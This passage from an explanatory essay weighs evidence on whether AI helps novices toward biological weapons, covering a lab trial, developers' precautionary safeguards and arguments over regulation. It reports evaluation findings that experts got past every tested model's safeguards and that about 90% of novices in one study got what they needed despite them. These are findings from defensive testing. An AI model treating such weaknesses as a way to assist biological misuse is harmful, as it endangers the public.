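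The laboratory trial supports each side on a different point. More than half of the novices grew cells without AI or a teacher, although this step was supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill. Jia and colleagues would expect that result, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, which is consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. The trial did not cover the later stages that she considers hardest. The Soviet example involved industrial-scale production, which a small group might not attempt.

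A model that can suggest why an experiment failed from a photograph of it is doing part of what the visiting Soviet scientists did, though it is still unclear how large a part. If it is a large part, AI is helping with the hard step in the invented example as well as the easy ones.

### Safeguards before proof

Some developers added safeguards without waiting for an answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological misuse, saying it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent that July. By then, every member of an industry group had committed to safeguards against large-scale misuse, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

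Timing is a strong argument for this. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then Anthropic had moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial of each model would always be acting on evidence about an old one. Safety margins in company policies serve a similar purpose, but they are hard to set when nobody knows how test scores relate to laboratory success.

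Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to starting from worst cases. She thinks rules based on fear can block useful research, and would rather governments study how scientists actually use AI, strengthen export controls and add inspections to the treaty that bans biological weapons. Her objection is stronger against broad restrictions on research than against a filter that a company can loosen if later trials are reassuring.

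The filters only partly work. The AI Security Institute found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of another model released six months earlier. But it found weaknesses in every system it tested. In the study of novices answering biology questions, about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting what they needed despite the safeguards.

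Experts in the 2025 survey put more trust in a combination of measures. They estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, using protected, closed-weight models and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders would together reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Screening works the same way even if the customer has used an open-weight model.
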